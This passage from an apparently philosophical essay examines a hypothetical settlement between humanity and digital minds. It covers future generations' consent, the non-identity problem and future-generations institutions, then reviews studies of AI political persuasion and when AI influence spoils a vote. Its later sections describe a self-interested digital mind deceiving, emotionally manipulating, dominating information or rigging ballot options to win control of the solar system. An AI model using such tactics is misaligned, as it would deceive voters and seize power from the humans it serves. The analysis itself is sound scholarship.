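Bostrom and Shulman also warn against making many specific permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove people's will to reverse them. Even a protective rule can go wrong, since a treaty bot that had to stop digital minds from altering human brains might also stop a dying woman from uploading hers. To avoid this, the bot could let humans relax their own protections while denying that power to digital minds. But a generation that gave up a protection might also give it up for everyone born later, so someone would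 have to speak for those people before the bot accepted the change.

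## Can anyone speak for people not yet born?

A generation could vote to relax one of a treaty bot's protections, but people born later would have no vote on that change. Consent is an act, and someone who does not exist yet can't sign, vote or object. An unconscious patient can't act either, but her doctors can ask her family what she would want, whereas someone who will be born in 2300 has no wishes yet and no one who knows her.

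The settlement would also partly determine which people are born. Derek Parfit argued in *The Non-Identity Problem* (1984) that a person's identity depends on when their parents conceived them. A month earlier or later, a different egg and sperm would have produced a different child. His example in *Energy Policy and the Further Future* is the British miners' strike of 1974, which made television close down an hour early and so changed the timing of thousands of conceptions. A settlement that changed people's work, wealth and homes would have a much larger effect. Two centuries later, probably nobody alive would have been born if humanity had chosen different terms.

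### Selling or leasing the solar system

Suppose humanity can either sell digital minds the solar system beyond Earth or lease it to them for 200 years. The table gives the quality of human life under each option, on a scale where 100 is excellent and 0 is barely worth living:

| | Next 200 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | 80 | 50 |
| Lease | 70 | 90 |

In a case adapted from Parfit's example about using up natural resources, people choose a sale over a lease. Mara, born 250 years later, lives at welfare level 50 and complains that the signers sold her inheritance. They could have answered that under the lease, many of her ancestors would never have met, and even the couples who did meet would have had different children, so Mara would not have existed. Because her life is worth living, the sale was not worse for her, or for anyone else alive in her time. This is the non-identity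 problem: a choice that determines who will exist seems to wrong none of those people.

The problem doesn't arise for children who are already alive when humanity signs, because they exist whatever the terms are. It also doesn't excuse carelessness that has no effect on when children are conceived. If an engineer skips a safety check on the treaty bot and the bot kills thousands of people two centuries later, the same people would probably have been born if he had done the check, so he has made them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

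### What the signers owe Mara

One reply is that people can violate someone's rights without making them worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* gives the example of a ticket agent who refuses to sell Smith a seat because of Smith's race. The plane crashes, killing everyone aboard. The refusal saved Smith's life, but it still violated Smith's rights.

Magnusson (2018), in *Children's rights and the non-identity problem*, argues that parents may wrong children by having them in conditions below a minimum standard of decency. Mara's life is probably well above any such minimum, so this view gives her no complaint about being poorer than people might have been. A right to self-government would give her a stronger basis for complaint. If the signers had also handed digital minds all powers of government, they would have violated that right however comfortable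 she was.

Parfit objected that people who are glad to be alive might waive such rights, and that others could treat them as waived in advance. Surgeons do something similar when they operate on an unconscious patient. David Velleman answered, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that being glad to be born does not waive a birthright. His answer seems right here, since a waiver is an act and Mara has not performed one. The surgeon also rescues someone already in danger, whereas the signers did not rescue Mara from anything.

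But appealing to rights can lead us to blame people too readily. Suppose an enslaved couple have a child who is certain to be born into slavery. Slavery violates the child's rights, but it is hard to blame the parents, who could not have had a free child. The signers would have a similar excuse if every available settlement had left later people without self-government, but they could have chosen the lease.

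Parfit thought a choice could be wrong even if it made no particular person worse off. If the same number of people will live either way, he thought the outcome is worse when those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. He imagined two medical programmes. One treats pregnant women to prevent a handicap in 1,000 children a year. The other advises women to delay conception for two months, so that 1,000 children without the handicap are born instead of 1,000 different children with it. Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile, although only the treatment makes any particular child better off. By the same reasoning, the sale is worse than the lease because 50 is less than 90, regardless of who the people are.

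Parfit's view is harder to apply if the sale and the lease would lead to different numbers of people, as they probably would. If the sale led to 20 billion people at level 50 and the lease to 10 billion at level 90, the sale would produce the larger total (1,000 billion against 900 billion) but the lower average. Maximising the total can favour an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Maximising the average can make it wrong for a couple to have a very happy child just because everyone else is even happier. Parfit's view also gives a reason to choose better terms without identifying anyone whose permission the signers needed.

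The signers might instead have duties to whoever will exist. They did not make Mara worse off, but they made "the people of 2300" worse off, in the sense that whoever fits that description has less. A university treasurer who spends the scholarship fund owed that money to the future winners, whoever they turned out to be, so he can't defend himself by showing that his spending changed who was born and won the scholarships.

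Parfit doubted that a familiar moral principle lies behind such descriptions, because no particular person is worse off. The treasurer has a duty because he accepted the job, but nobody appointed the signers to look after humanity's inheritance. Someone who agreed with Jefferson that the living hold the earth only in usufruct, a right to use it without damaging it, would say the signers had that duty anyway. If so, a person could represent future people without knowing who they will be.

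### Approval after the fact

Perhaps people born later could make up for their missing consent by approving the settlement. In law, a person can often ratify a contract made in their name without authority, but English judges traditionally required that the person already existed when the contract was made. In *Kelner v Baxter* (1866), promoters bought wine for a hotel company they had not yet formed. The company later approved the purchase, but the court held that it could not ratify the contract, and the promoters had to pay. People in 2300 could still adopt a settlement from then on, which is the aim of periodic renewal, but only if they were free to reject it.

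Mara might approve of the sale only because she would not exist without it. Parfit describes a drunk driver who injures you so badly that you lose a leg. A year later, the injury keeps you out of a war in which you would have died. You might later be glad the crash happened, but you never consented to being hit.

The settlement would also have influenced Mara's opinion of it. Her teachers might have told her that the sale saved humanity, her news might have come from digital minds that benefited from it, and she might never have met anyone who wanted to leave Earth. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), John Stuart Mill argued that men had used the whole force of education to make women willing to obey. If 95% of Mara's contemporaries approved of the sale, it could be because the terms were good or because they had been taught to approve.

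Every society influences its children, and many people who grew up in democracies have good reasons for supporting democracy. Mara's approval would count for more if she had heard the best case against the sale, and if most people who had not been educated by digital minds agreed with her. Disapproval would be stronger evidence, because if people rejected a settlement they had been taught all their lives to admire, there would probably be something wrong with it.

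### Commissioners and committees

Waiting to hear from future generations does not protect them while the living negotiate. Several countries have therefore asked officials or legislators to consider them. *Constitutions, Democratic Self-Determination and the Institutional Empowerment of Future Generations* (Rose, 2016) describes the offices created for this purpose in Israel, Hungary and Wales. Finland gave the task to a parliamentary committee.

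| Body | Main powers | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | Review bills, join committee debates, obtain state information, help draft laws | Worked from 2001 to 2006; formally abolished in 2010 |
| Hungary's Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations | Investigate complaints, challenge laws in court, suspend some official decisions | Began in 2008; lost its independence and some powers and staff after 2011 |
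| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner | Advise and investigate public bodies, make recommendations they must answer | In office since 2016 |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Study long-term issues, prepare parliament's reply to the government's report on the future | Began in 1993; permanent since 2000 |

The Israeli commissioner had no veto, but his written recommendations could delay a bill considerably. Rose reports that the official reason for closing the office was its cost, and that members of parliament increasingly objected to experts intervening in political decisions. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government reduced the commissioner to a sub-office as part of a wider constitutional reform, so it is harder to tell whether the commissioner's powers provoked the change.

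The Welsh and Finnish bodies have weaker powers and have lasted longer. Four cases are too few to show that weakness explains survival, but a legislature clearly has more reason to abolish an office that gets in its way. Weak bodies can still have some influence. In 2019 Wales's first minister cancelled a motorway that the commissioner, Sophie Howe, had opposed, though he also objected to its cost.

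Rose warns that an advisory office may become a substitute for taking later people's interests seriously, and that one with a veto may bring government to a halt. He suggests that a constitution could protect such an office. Later people might then struggle to abolish it, even if they thought it represented their own descendants badly.

### Delay and trusteeship

Giving future people their own seats in parliament is difficult because nobody knows how many seats they should have or who should elect their representatives. Ekeli (2009), in *Constitutional Experiments*, proposes giving new powers to ordinary legislators instead. If at least a third of them believed a bill could seriously harm later generations, they could delay its final passage until after an election or demand a referendum. The referendum would take place one to two years later to give voters time to study the question.

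The minority would have to present a plausible case that the bill could cause serious harm. The bill's supporters would then have to rebut that case, and a court could settle disputes over whether the delay was justified. Ekeli accepts that legislators might invoke future generations just to obstruct a bill they disliked, but replies that they would still have to argue in public about its long-term effects, and that voters might punish obvious abuse. In a debate over a settlement with digital minds, both sides could sincerely claim to speak for later people, one warning against a permanent sale and the other against a war. Ekeli's rule would give them time to argue, but the living would still make the decision.

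Thompson (2010), in *Representing Future Generations*, proposes independent trustees who would protect later people's ability to govern themselves, without trying to guess everything those people might want. Thompson adapts Locke's rule that someone who takes land should leave "enough and as good" for others, arguing that each generation should leave the next at least as much capacity for democratic decisions as it has. A more demanding version would require each generation to leave as much as it can without reducing its own capacity.

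Thompson's model is the Roman tribunes, officials who protected the common people and could veto laws, though a modern trustee would have milder powers. According to Rose, Thompson would let trustees demand that governments assess how policies affect later generations' democratic capacities, and call conventions to revise the constitution. The trustees could be a commission, which could recruit experts, or a citizens' assembly, which would more closely resemble the people it represented.

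Rose points out that even this imposes a value on later people, who might be happy without self-government. But people who govern themselves can give up some of their power later, whereas people who have lost that power may be unable to recover it. Thompson's trustees would have a strong reason to oppose giving digital minds permanent control of government. They would have much less reason to oppose the sale of the outer planets, because people can govern themselves without owning those planets.

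### The Future Design experiments

A trustee also has to persuade other people to give something up. Researchers in Japan's Future Design movement have tested whether it helps if someone in the room speaks for an imaginary future generation.

In an experiment at Kochi University of Technology, Kamijo and colleagues (2017) put 180 students into groups of three and arranged the groups in chains of five. Each group stood for a generation. The first group could share 3,600 yen by choosing option A or 2,700 yen by choosing option B. Choosing A reduced both amounts for the next group by 900 yen, while choosing B left them unchanged. If the first two groups both chose A, the third could get at most 1,800 yen. Later groups could not repay earlier ones for choosing B or punish them for choosing A.

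In seven of the twelve chains, one member of each group had to negotiate on behalf of later groups, though that member's own payment still came from what the current group received. Groups with such a representative chose B 60% of the time (21 of 35), compared with 28% (7 of 25) for groups without one. The representatives also seem to have influenced their fellow members, 54% of whom favoured B by the end of the discussion, compared with 28% of participants in groups without a representative. But 10 of the 33 representatives whose final position the researchers could classify favoured A, the option that hurt later groups.

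A representative made the most difference in groups whose members cared less about others. Groups without a representative chose B only when all three members tended to weigh other people's payoffs as well as their own, but groups with one often chose B however many such members they had.

The gap between 60% and 28% is large, but the 60 groups were not independent, because each could see the earlier choices in its chain on a whiteboard. Kamijo and colleagues also note that Japanese students might have felt pressure to do what their professors seemed to want, and that participants could see members of later groups in the waiting room. Everyone also knew that those groups wanted more money, whereas someone speaking for people in 2300 would not know whether they wanted an untouched Moon or a lunar mine.

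Researchers later ran tests outside the university. In Bangladesh, Shahrier and colleagues (2017) found that rural groups chose the sustainable option much more often than urban ones, so the choice rates from one Japanese university may not hold elsewhere.

*Reconciling intergenerational conflicts with imaginary future generations* (Hara, Yoshioka and colleagues, 2017) reports an exercise in which some residents of Yahaba, a Japanese town, planned for its future as themselves, while others imagined living there in 2060. The two groups then negotiated a shared plan. The paper describes this as the first such exercise with residents of a Japanese municipality. The exercise shows that ordinary people can take on the role of future residents, but nobody can yet ask the actual residents of 2060 whether the plan was good.

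### What a trustee may do without permission

Future people cannot appoint a representative or vote a bad one out of office, as Ekeli and Thompson both accept. Thompson answers that a representative can at least be accountable to the requirements of the office. Other people can then use those requirements to criticise the representative, but future people still have not chosen her.

Representatives of people not yet born need less authority to preserve those people's options than to give them away. If a representative wrongly blocks a permanent sale, people born later can still sell, but if she wrongly approves it, they may have nothing left to sell. She could also let living people waive a protection for themselves, such as a ban on altering human brains, while keeping it for people born later.

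The argument is weaker when refusal is irreversible too, as it would be if digital minds responded by seizing the whole solar system.

Under the Variation of Trusts Act 1958, an English court can approve changes to a family trust on behalf of children and people not yet born, normally only if the changes would benefit them. In *Re Weston's Settlements* (1969), the Court of Appeal refused to let a family move its trusts to Jersey to save tax. Lord Denning thought that a childhood in England might be worth more to the beneficiaries than the money. The judges had authority because the trusts fell under English law, but no court has comparable authority over everything humanity might give up in a settlement with digital minds.

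Two international documents address the interests of future generations, but neither is legally binding, and neither gives anyone the power to accept or refuse a settlement on their behalf. In February 2023 a group of legal experts adopted the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, which treat later people as having human rights and each generation as a trustee of the Earth. In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, in which governments promised to safeguard later people's needs and interests.

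### Digital minds not yet made

The UN declaration describes future generations as those that do not yet exist and will inherit this planet. This wording was meant for humans. It might also cover a digital mind that someone switches on in Norway next century, but it would not easily cover one built near Jupiter, which might never inherit Earth.

Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, cite an estimate that 100 trillion people may live in the future if humanity stays on Earth. Allowing for even a small chance that people settle other stars, or that future minds are digital, raises the expected number to between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>45</sup>. They advise treating such figures with great caution. At the lower end of that range, 100 trillion humans would be one ten-thousandth of the total, the same as the share of resources humans would get in the 99.99% bargain.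 A trustee who weighted every expected mind equally might think the bargain fair, while one who represented only humans might call it a disaster.

The same trustee should not represent both future humans and future digital minds, just as a lawyer should not act for both the buyer and the seller of a house. If humans and digital minds approved a settlement separately, each side would need its own trustee. Future digital minds would be entitled to one because they would have to live under the terms. This would not oblige anyone to create them, just as a promise to treat future employees well does not oblige a company to hire.

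The non-identity problem might apply less to future digital minds than to future humans. A company could finish building a digital mind and store it until the settlement was signed. Depending on the terms, the same mind could then start life as a free agent or as someone's property, so bad terms could leave that mind worse off. But if the company had designed it to approve of the terms, its later approval would be even weaker evidence than Mara's.

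Existing digital minds may not be able to speak for their future copies, even if the copies would share their goals and memories. A copy made after its original agreed to a settlement would remember agreeing, but it would not have signed anything itself, and its interests could differ from the original's. For example, an original that owned property might accept terms under which its copies owned nothing.

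## How far can AI systems already move public opinion?

The people alive when a settlement is made would have to decide for everyone born later, and many of them might first have discussed it with an AI system. Today's systems may not be digital minds, but researchers can already measure how they influence people. One conversation with a leading model can shift political opinions more than a champion debater can, though most of the shift disappears within months.

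### Persuasion by volume of facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), and rated the statement again. The researchers had told the model which side to argue, on one of 707 issues. A typical version of the AI shifted opinion by 9.4 points in about nine minutes, compared with a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

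The models were most persuasive when they gave people a lot of information. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Using personal details about the participant added less than half a point, despite widespread fears about messages tailored to each voter.

Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. But two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a separate model to pick the most persuasive of at least twelve replies. With its help, a small model that anyone can download was about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, so a campaign might not need a leading company's permission to use persuasive AI.

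These gains often made the models less accurate. In fact-checking, 81% of their claims were rated accurate overall, but the more persuasive version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to use facts. The researchers estimate that an AI combining every persuasive feature would shift opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

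The false claims may have been a by-product of pushing models for more facts. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author, suspects that a model asked for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

### Candidates and a ballot measure

*Nature* published a companion study by Hause Lin and colleagues on the same day. In the American part, 2,306 people chatted before the 2024 presidential election with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

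*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations with chatbots raised support for the candidate the model promoted by two or three points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. Waldron reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters only 1.51 points towards Trump. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections, the models moved opposing voters by about ten points.

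The largest shift came in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Vargiu and Nai report a double-digit shift, and Scientific American reports a sample of 500 people. Of the four tests, this small one may be the most like a vote on a settlement, because few people would have a lifelong loyalty to one side of a question about digital minds, whereas most already had firm opinions of Harris and Trump.

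Lin and colleagues told the models to stick to facts. Most of the models' claims were accurate, but those supporting right-leaning candidates were less accurate in all three countries. Rand points out that accurate claims can also mislead by omission. For example, a model could truthfully describe how rich the 99.99% bargain would make people without mentioning what they would give up.

### AI against champion debaters

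*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has since compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with skilled human persuaders. The researchers ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. They did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

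The 56 elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose which policy issues everyone would argue about. They had three weeks' notice, paid time for research and a top prize of £1,000. The AI still beat them, along with every other group:

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
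| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made more factual claims, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI's lead seems to come mainly from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Under those limits, it also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37.

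Few people could check 37 claims during a 14-minute chat, and whether participants thought a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of that persuader's claims that were false. This would be a serious weakness in a debate over a settlement, where many claims would concern technology that voters did not understand.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the people who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect reliably.

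### From points to votes

A ten-point shift in opinion does not mean that 10% of people changed sides. If everyone moved from 20 to 30 on the scale, they would all still oppose the proposal, but a move from 45 to 55 would change everyone's side.

Some of the studies also counted people who changed sides. In the contest with debaters, 48% of people who had opposed the AI's position supported it afterwards, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. In Lin's experiments, roughly one in ten people in Canada and Poland changed how they said they would vote, as did about one in 25 in the United States. Rand gave these figures to AFP in The Star's *Studies* (2025) and cautioned that they reflect voting intentions rather than actual votes.

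A few voters switching sides can decide a close vote. Suppose a settlement is set to pass 52% to 48%. If 3% of all voters switch from yes to no, it fails 49% to 51%. The gap changes by six points because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. If those voters stayed home instead, the settlement would still pass, with 49 yes votes for every 48 no votes. If one conversation in ten made someone switch, a campaign would have to talk to 30% of all voters to switch 3%.

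AI might also change a result without changing anyone's mind. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which models urged 14,779 UK adults to support causes such as nuclear disarmament. Participants could sign a real petition with their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

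The approaches that changed opinions most differed from those that won the most signatures. Arguing from facts about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Most of the effect on signing came from people who already supported the cause.

AI systems could change the result of a vote by raising turnout on one side. Suppose 48% of adults favour a settlement, 52% oppose it, and 60% of each group votes. Raising turnout among supporters to 66% would let them win. Voting takes more effort than signing an online petition, though, so AI systems could have a much smaller effect on turnout than on petition signing.

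In the contest with human persuaders, participants could also give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, talking to professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21 pence. Neither effect was detectable when participants received another £1 about four and a half months later.

### Why real campaigns may achieve less

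The researchers paid people to take part, but real voters can ignore a chatbot. In July 2026, NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* gave one company's estimate that 5% to 10% of people reply to campaign texts, and that 10% to 20% of those who reply exchange ten or more messages. That is 0.5% to 2% of the people contacted.

A group supporting Chris Taylor, who won a seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court in 2026, used an AI assistant to text voters. According to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*, it messaged more than a million people and had more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks. Wisconsin Public Radio reports that the group targeted undecided voters.

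If 1% of the people contacted had a conversation and each of them moved by 13 points, the average shift among everyone contacted would be 0.13 points. Taylor won by a large margin, so the texts are unlikely to have decided the race. The company counted conversations, not changed votes. For comparison, Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point.

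CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported on 30 October 2026 that a growing number of campaigns in the American midterm elections were using AI to text voters. One candidate, Ace Parsi, described himself as "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters in West Virginia.

The fact that persuasion fades is less reassuring than it seems, because people vote on a particular day. If they spoke to a persuasive AI the evening before a vote on a settlement, nearly all of the effect might remain when they voted. Even if they changed their minds back by the following summer, they couldn't undo an irreversible settlement.

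Rival campaigns could also cancel each other out, because current models will generally argue for either side. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in tests that began in August 2025, four leading models agreed to argue their assigned side in every conversation. But Hackenburg and colleagues warn in their study of expert persuaders that developers could decide which positions their models will argue for. In a vote on a settlement, the digital minds who stood to benefit might also be the best persuaders, and opponents might have none as good on their side.

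Voters might be suspicious of an AI that argued for its own interests. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) finds that models are less persuasive when people think the models are politically biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) finds, across two studies with about 3,200 Americans, that warning people beforehand reduced AI's persuasive effect by roughly 46%.

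A campaign could avoid some of this suspicion by hiding its use of AI. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) describes groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep consistent identities, pursue a shared goal and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. One operator could run thousands of accounts. They could join online communities and gradually change the discussion without persuading anyone to talk to a campaign's chatbot.

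There is much less evidence about how well this would work. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026) still lists when such accounts become influential as a question for future research. Seeing fifty apparently independent neighbours support a settlement might persuade someone more than a single chatbot could, but we can't infer how much more from experiments with single chatbots.

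### One adviser for most voters

Most of these limits would matter less if one AI system advised most voters every day for years. People would come to it for help with other things, so it would not have to find an audience. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, and some of those conversations are about politics.

The adviser would also know its users well. The persuaders in the experiments were strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective. Someone whose AI had helped her through a divorce might trust its view of a settlement with digital minds more than a canvasser's.

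Repeated conversations might make up for the fading of each one's effect. Suppose an adviser nudges someone half a point towards accepting a settlement every week, and that a seventh of each nudge is permanent while the rest fades by a quarter each week. About 41% of a nudge would then remain after four weeks, close to what the experiments found after a month. The person would have moved about 5 points after one year and 9 after two.

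This calculation assumes that the lasting parts of the nudges add up. Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to future research whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect. People might instead stop responding to an argument after hearing it fifty times.

If everyone relied on the same adviser, a slight bias in it would push them all in the same direction, with no rival system to counter it. The effect would also be hard to detect. The experiments could measure persuasion because some participants had no persuasive conversation, but if nearly everyone had used the adviser for years, there might be few people left for comparison. Researchers might see support for a settlement rise by ten points and be unable to tell whether the adviser had caused it.

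The same system could leave voters better informed by honestly explaining what each clause of a long settlement meant for them. But voters would have trouble telling an honest adviser from a slanted one if they were as bad at spotting false claims as the participants in the experiments.

### Opinions about rights for digital minds

A campaign over a settlement would start from what people already think about digital minds. The best-known evidence is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) surveys, run by the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation. In 2023, one in five American adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient, meaning able to have experiences, and 38% would support legal rights for sentient AI if it existed. But 69% supported banning its development, so some people must have wanted both a ban and, if the ban failed, legal rights.

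Americans' opinions about AI changed quickly between 2021 and 2023. Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety* reports that they became more likely to see minds in AI systems and more concerned about how people treat these systems. They also came to expect more harm from AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, which may explain part of the change. By 2023 the median respondent expected sentient AI within five years.

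The 38% figure is a weak guide to how people would vote. Respondents were told to imagine that the AI was sentient, but in a real vote many people would doubt that digital minds had any experiences. The question was also about legal rights, not votes or a share of the universe, and the surveys covered only Americans, who are about 4% of humanity.

Answers may also depend on how researchers find their respondents. Much research on attitudes to digital minds uses Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024* put the same questions to 1,510 Americans from Prolific and 1,099 from the polling company Ipsos to compare the results. Hackenburg and colleagues also recruited through Prolific, so their participants may differ from voters who wouldn't join such a site.

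People seldom have to defend a view on the rights of digital minds, and many may form one only when surveyed. In the contest with human persuaders, the AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew little about an issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. If the same holds for opinions about digital minds, a poll taken before a campaign over a settlement might be a poor guide to the result.

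## When does influence before a vote spoil the result?

Changing voters' minds does not by itself spoil a vote. Every campaign tries to do it, and a candidate who wins by giving better speeches has still won. Suppose AI systems moved opinion on a settlement by ten points, roughly what one conversation has done in experiments, and the settlement then passed by four points. The losing side would say that this influence had spoiled the vote, but they would be right only if it differed from ordinary persuasion in some way that matters.

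There are at least five ways it could, shown here for a vote on selling digital minds the solar system beyond Earth:

| Fault | Example | What remains if the digital mind says only true things |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | It predicts famine if humans refuse to sell, knowing there would be none | Misleading omissions |
| Manipulation | It sends a widower an openly simulated message from his late wife, asking him to vote yes | All of it |
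| Dominance of information | It runs nearly every news service and personal adviser | All of it |
| Interest in the outcome | It will own the planets if the sale passes | All of it |
| Control over the options | It drafts the ballot and leaves out a lease | All of it |

Truthfulness would solve less than people might hope, because voters would also have to know that the digital mind was truthful. Bostrom and Shulman point out that humans would find this hard to verify even if the mind were truthful.

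Some appeals to emotion aren't manipulative. A photograph of a starving child can give someone a good reason to care about a famine. A useful test for manipulation is whether the same technique would work just as well for a bad proposal. If the widower would vote for either a sale or a lease because his wife's voice asked him to, he has learned nothing about either option from the message.

A skilled persuader could change what a person thinks on reflection, so it is too weak a test here to ask whether he endorses his choice on reflection, as some philosophers would. Bostrom and Shulman describe changes of motivation that persist because the person who has changed no longer wants to change back. John Christman's theory of autonomy also considers how someone came to have a desire, and whether they would reject that process if they knew about it. For a vote, we need only conclude that people's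 satisfaction afterwards can't show that the influence was fair.

An interest in the outcome becomes a problem when it is combined with dominance. If a digital mind has a stake in a sale and decides what five billion people hear about it, it has a reason to leave out the best arguments against the sale. Having an interest is not a fault by itself, since unions campaign for higher wages and the human voters would have a large stake in the sale too.

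Control over the options can decide a vote even among well-informed people. Suppose voters fall into three equal groups with these preferences:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sale | Lease | No settlement |
| 2 | Lease | No settlement | Sale |
| 3 | No settlement | Sale | Lease |

Majority preferences can form a cycle, as the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. For example, two-thirds of voters may prefer a sale to a lease, two-thirds a lease to no settlement, and two-thirds no settlement to a sale. If the first vote is between a lease and no settlement, the lease wins and then loses to the sale. If the first vote is between a sale and no settlement, no settlement wins and then loses to the lease. As long as people vote for what they prefer at each stage, whoever sets the order can choose the result without saying anything false.

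### Can a party produce its own permission?

A more general objection is that the procedure would be circular. Digital minds would need human agreement because they have no right to take what belongs to humans without it. If they also produced that agreement, they would be giving themselves the right, much as an employee would be approving her own expenses if she guided her manager's hand to sign the form.

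Taken literally, this argument would invalidate ordinary medical consent. A surgeon needs a patient's permission to operate, and usually gets it by explaining why the operation is a good idea. The explanation produces the consent, but the consent is still valid, and would be less valid without the explanation. The surgeon doesn't control the answer. The patient can ask another doctor, and might well refuse if the operation were pointless.

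The objection is more convincing if it claims only that agreement can't authorise a party that got it by methods that would have worked just as well for bad terms. A balanced account of the sale passes this test because it would put people off a bad one. Hiding every alternative fails, as does filling the news with arguments for one side, even if each argument is true.

Honest advisers mostly escape the objection because they gain no power from their clients' decisions. Advisers who benefit are a harder case. When someone makes a large gift to a person whose guidance she relies on, English law may presume that she did not act freely. The recipient must then show that she did, often by proving that someone independent advised her. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had joined a religious sisterhood and given its superior most of her property. The sisterhood's rules forbade her to consult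 outsiders without permission. The judges found no deception, and no pressure beyond what came from her training and vows. They still thought she could have recovered what was left of the money if she had not waited about six years after leaving to sue.

Parents influence what their children want more thoroughly than any campaign could. But parental authority doesn't rest on a child's consent, and it ends when the child grows up. If a father raised his daughter to believe that at eighteen she must give him what her grandmother left her, we would have good reason to doubt that she consented freely, even if she signed the papers.

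Elected governments are the closest comparison, since they claim authority from people whose schools they have run. But they share this influence with families, newspapers and rival parties, and a child who starts school at five in a country with elections every four years will see at least three elections before turning eighteen. Voters regularly vote out the governments that educated them. North Korea's government faces no such risk. In 2014 it announced that every voter in Kim Jong Un's district had turned out and voted for him, but that result doesn't show whether they wanted him.

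A digital mind that was somewhat better than humans at debating would be more like an elected government, provided that it had capable opponents. One that had advised nearly everyone for thirty years could be more like the sisterhood. It might have had the power to secure a yes and chosen not to use it. The vote could then still be free, but people would need some reason to think the mind had held back, just as people who lend money to a hypnotist would need some reason to think he hadn't hypnotised them.

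### One wrong source and a billion voters

Voters who think separately can also offset one another's mistakes. Condorcet published a result about this in a 1785 book, and it is now called the jury theorem. Suppose a question has a right answer, such as whether a treaty bot will do what its makers promise, and each voter independently has a 55% chance of getting it right. A majority of three voters will be right 57% of the time, a majority of 101 about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 more than 99.9% of the time. On average, 551 of the 1,001 voters will be right, and that number usually varies by only about 16 either way, so it will almost never fall to 500.

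Condorcet's jury theorem depends on voters judging independently. If each independent voter has a 55% chance of being right, but 10% of voters copy one mistaken source, on average only 49.5% of all voters will be right (55% of the other 90%), just short of a majority. The threshold is about 9%, because 55% of the remaining 91% is about half. If a larger share copies the source, adding voters while that share stays the same makes the majority less likely to be right. When 100 of 1,001 voters copy it, the majority will be right about 37% of the time, but when 100,000 of a million do, the majority has practically no chance of being right.

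A vote can tolerate more copying when voters are more often right. If each independent voter is right 60% of the time, the turning point is about 17%, and at 70% it is about 29%. If they are right only 45% of the time, as they might be about unfamiliar technology, the majority in a large electorate will nearly always be wrong even if nobody copies anyone.

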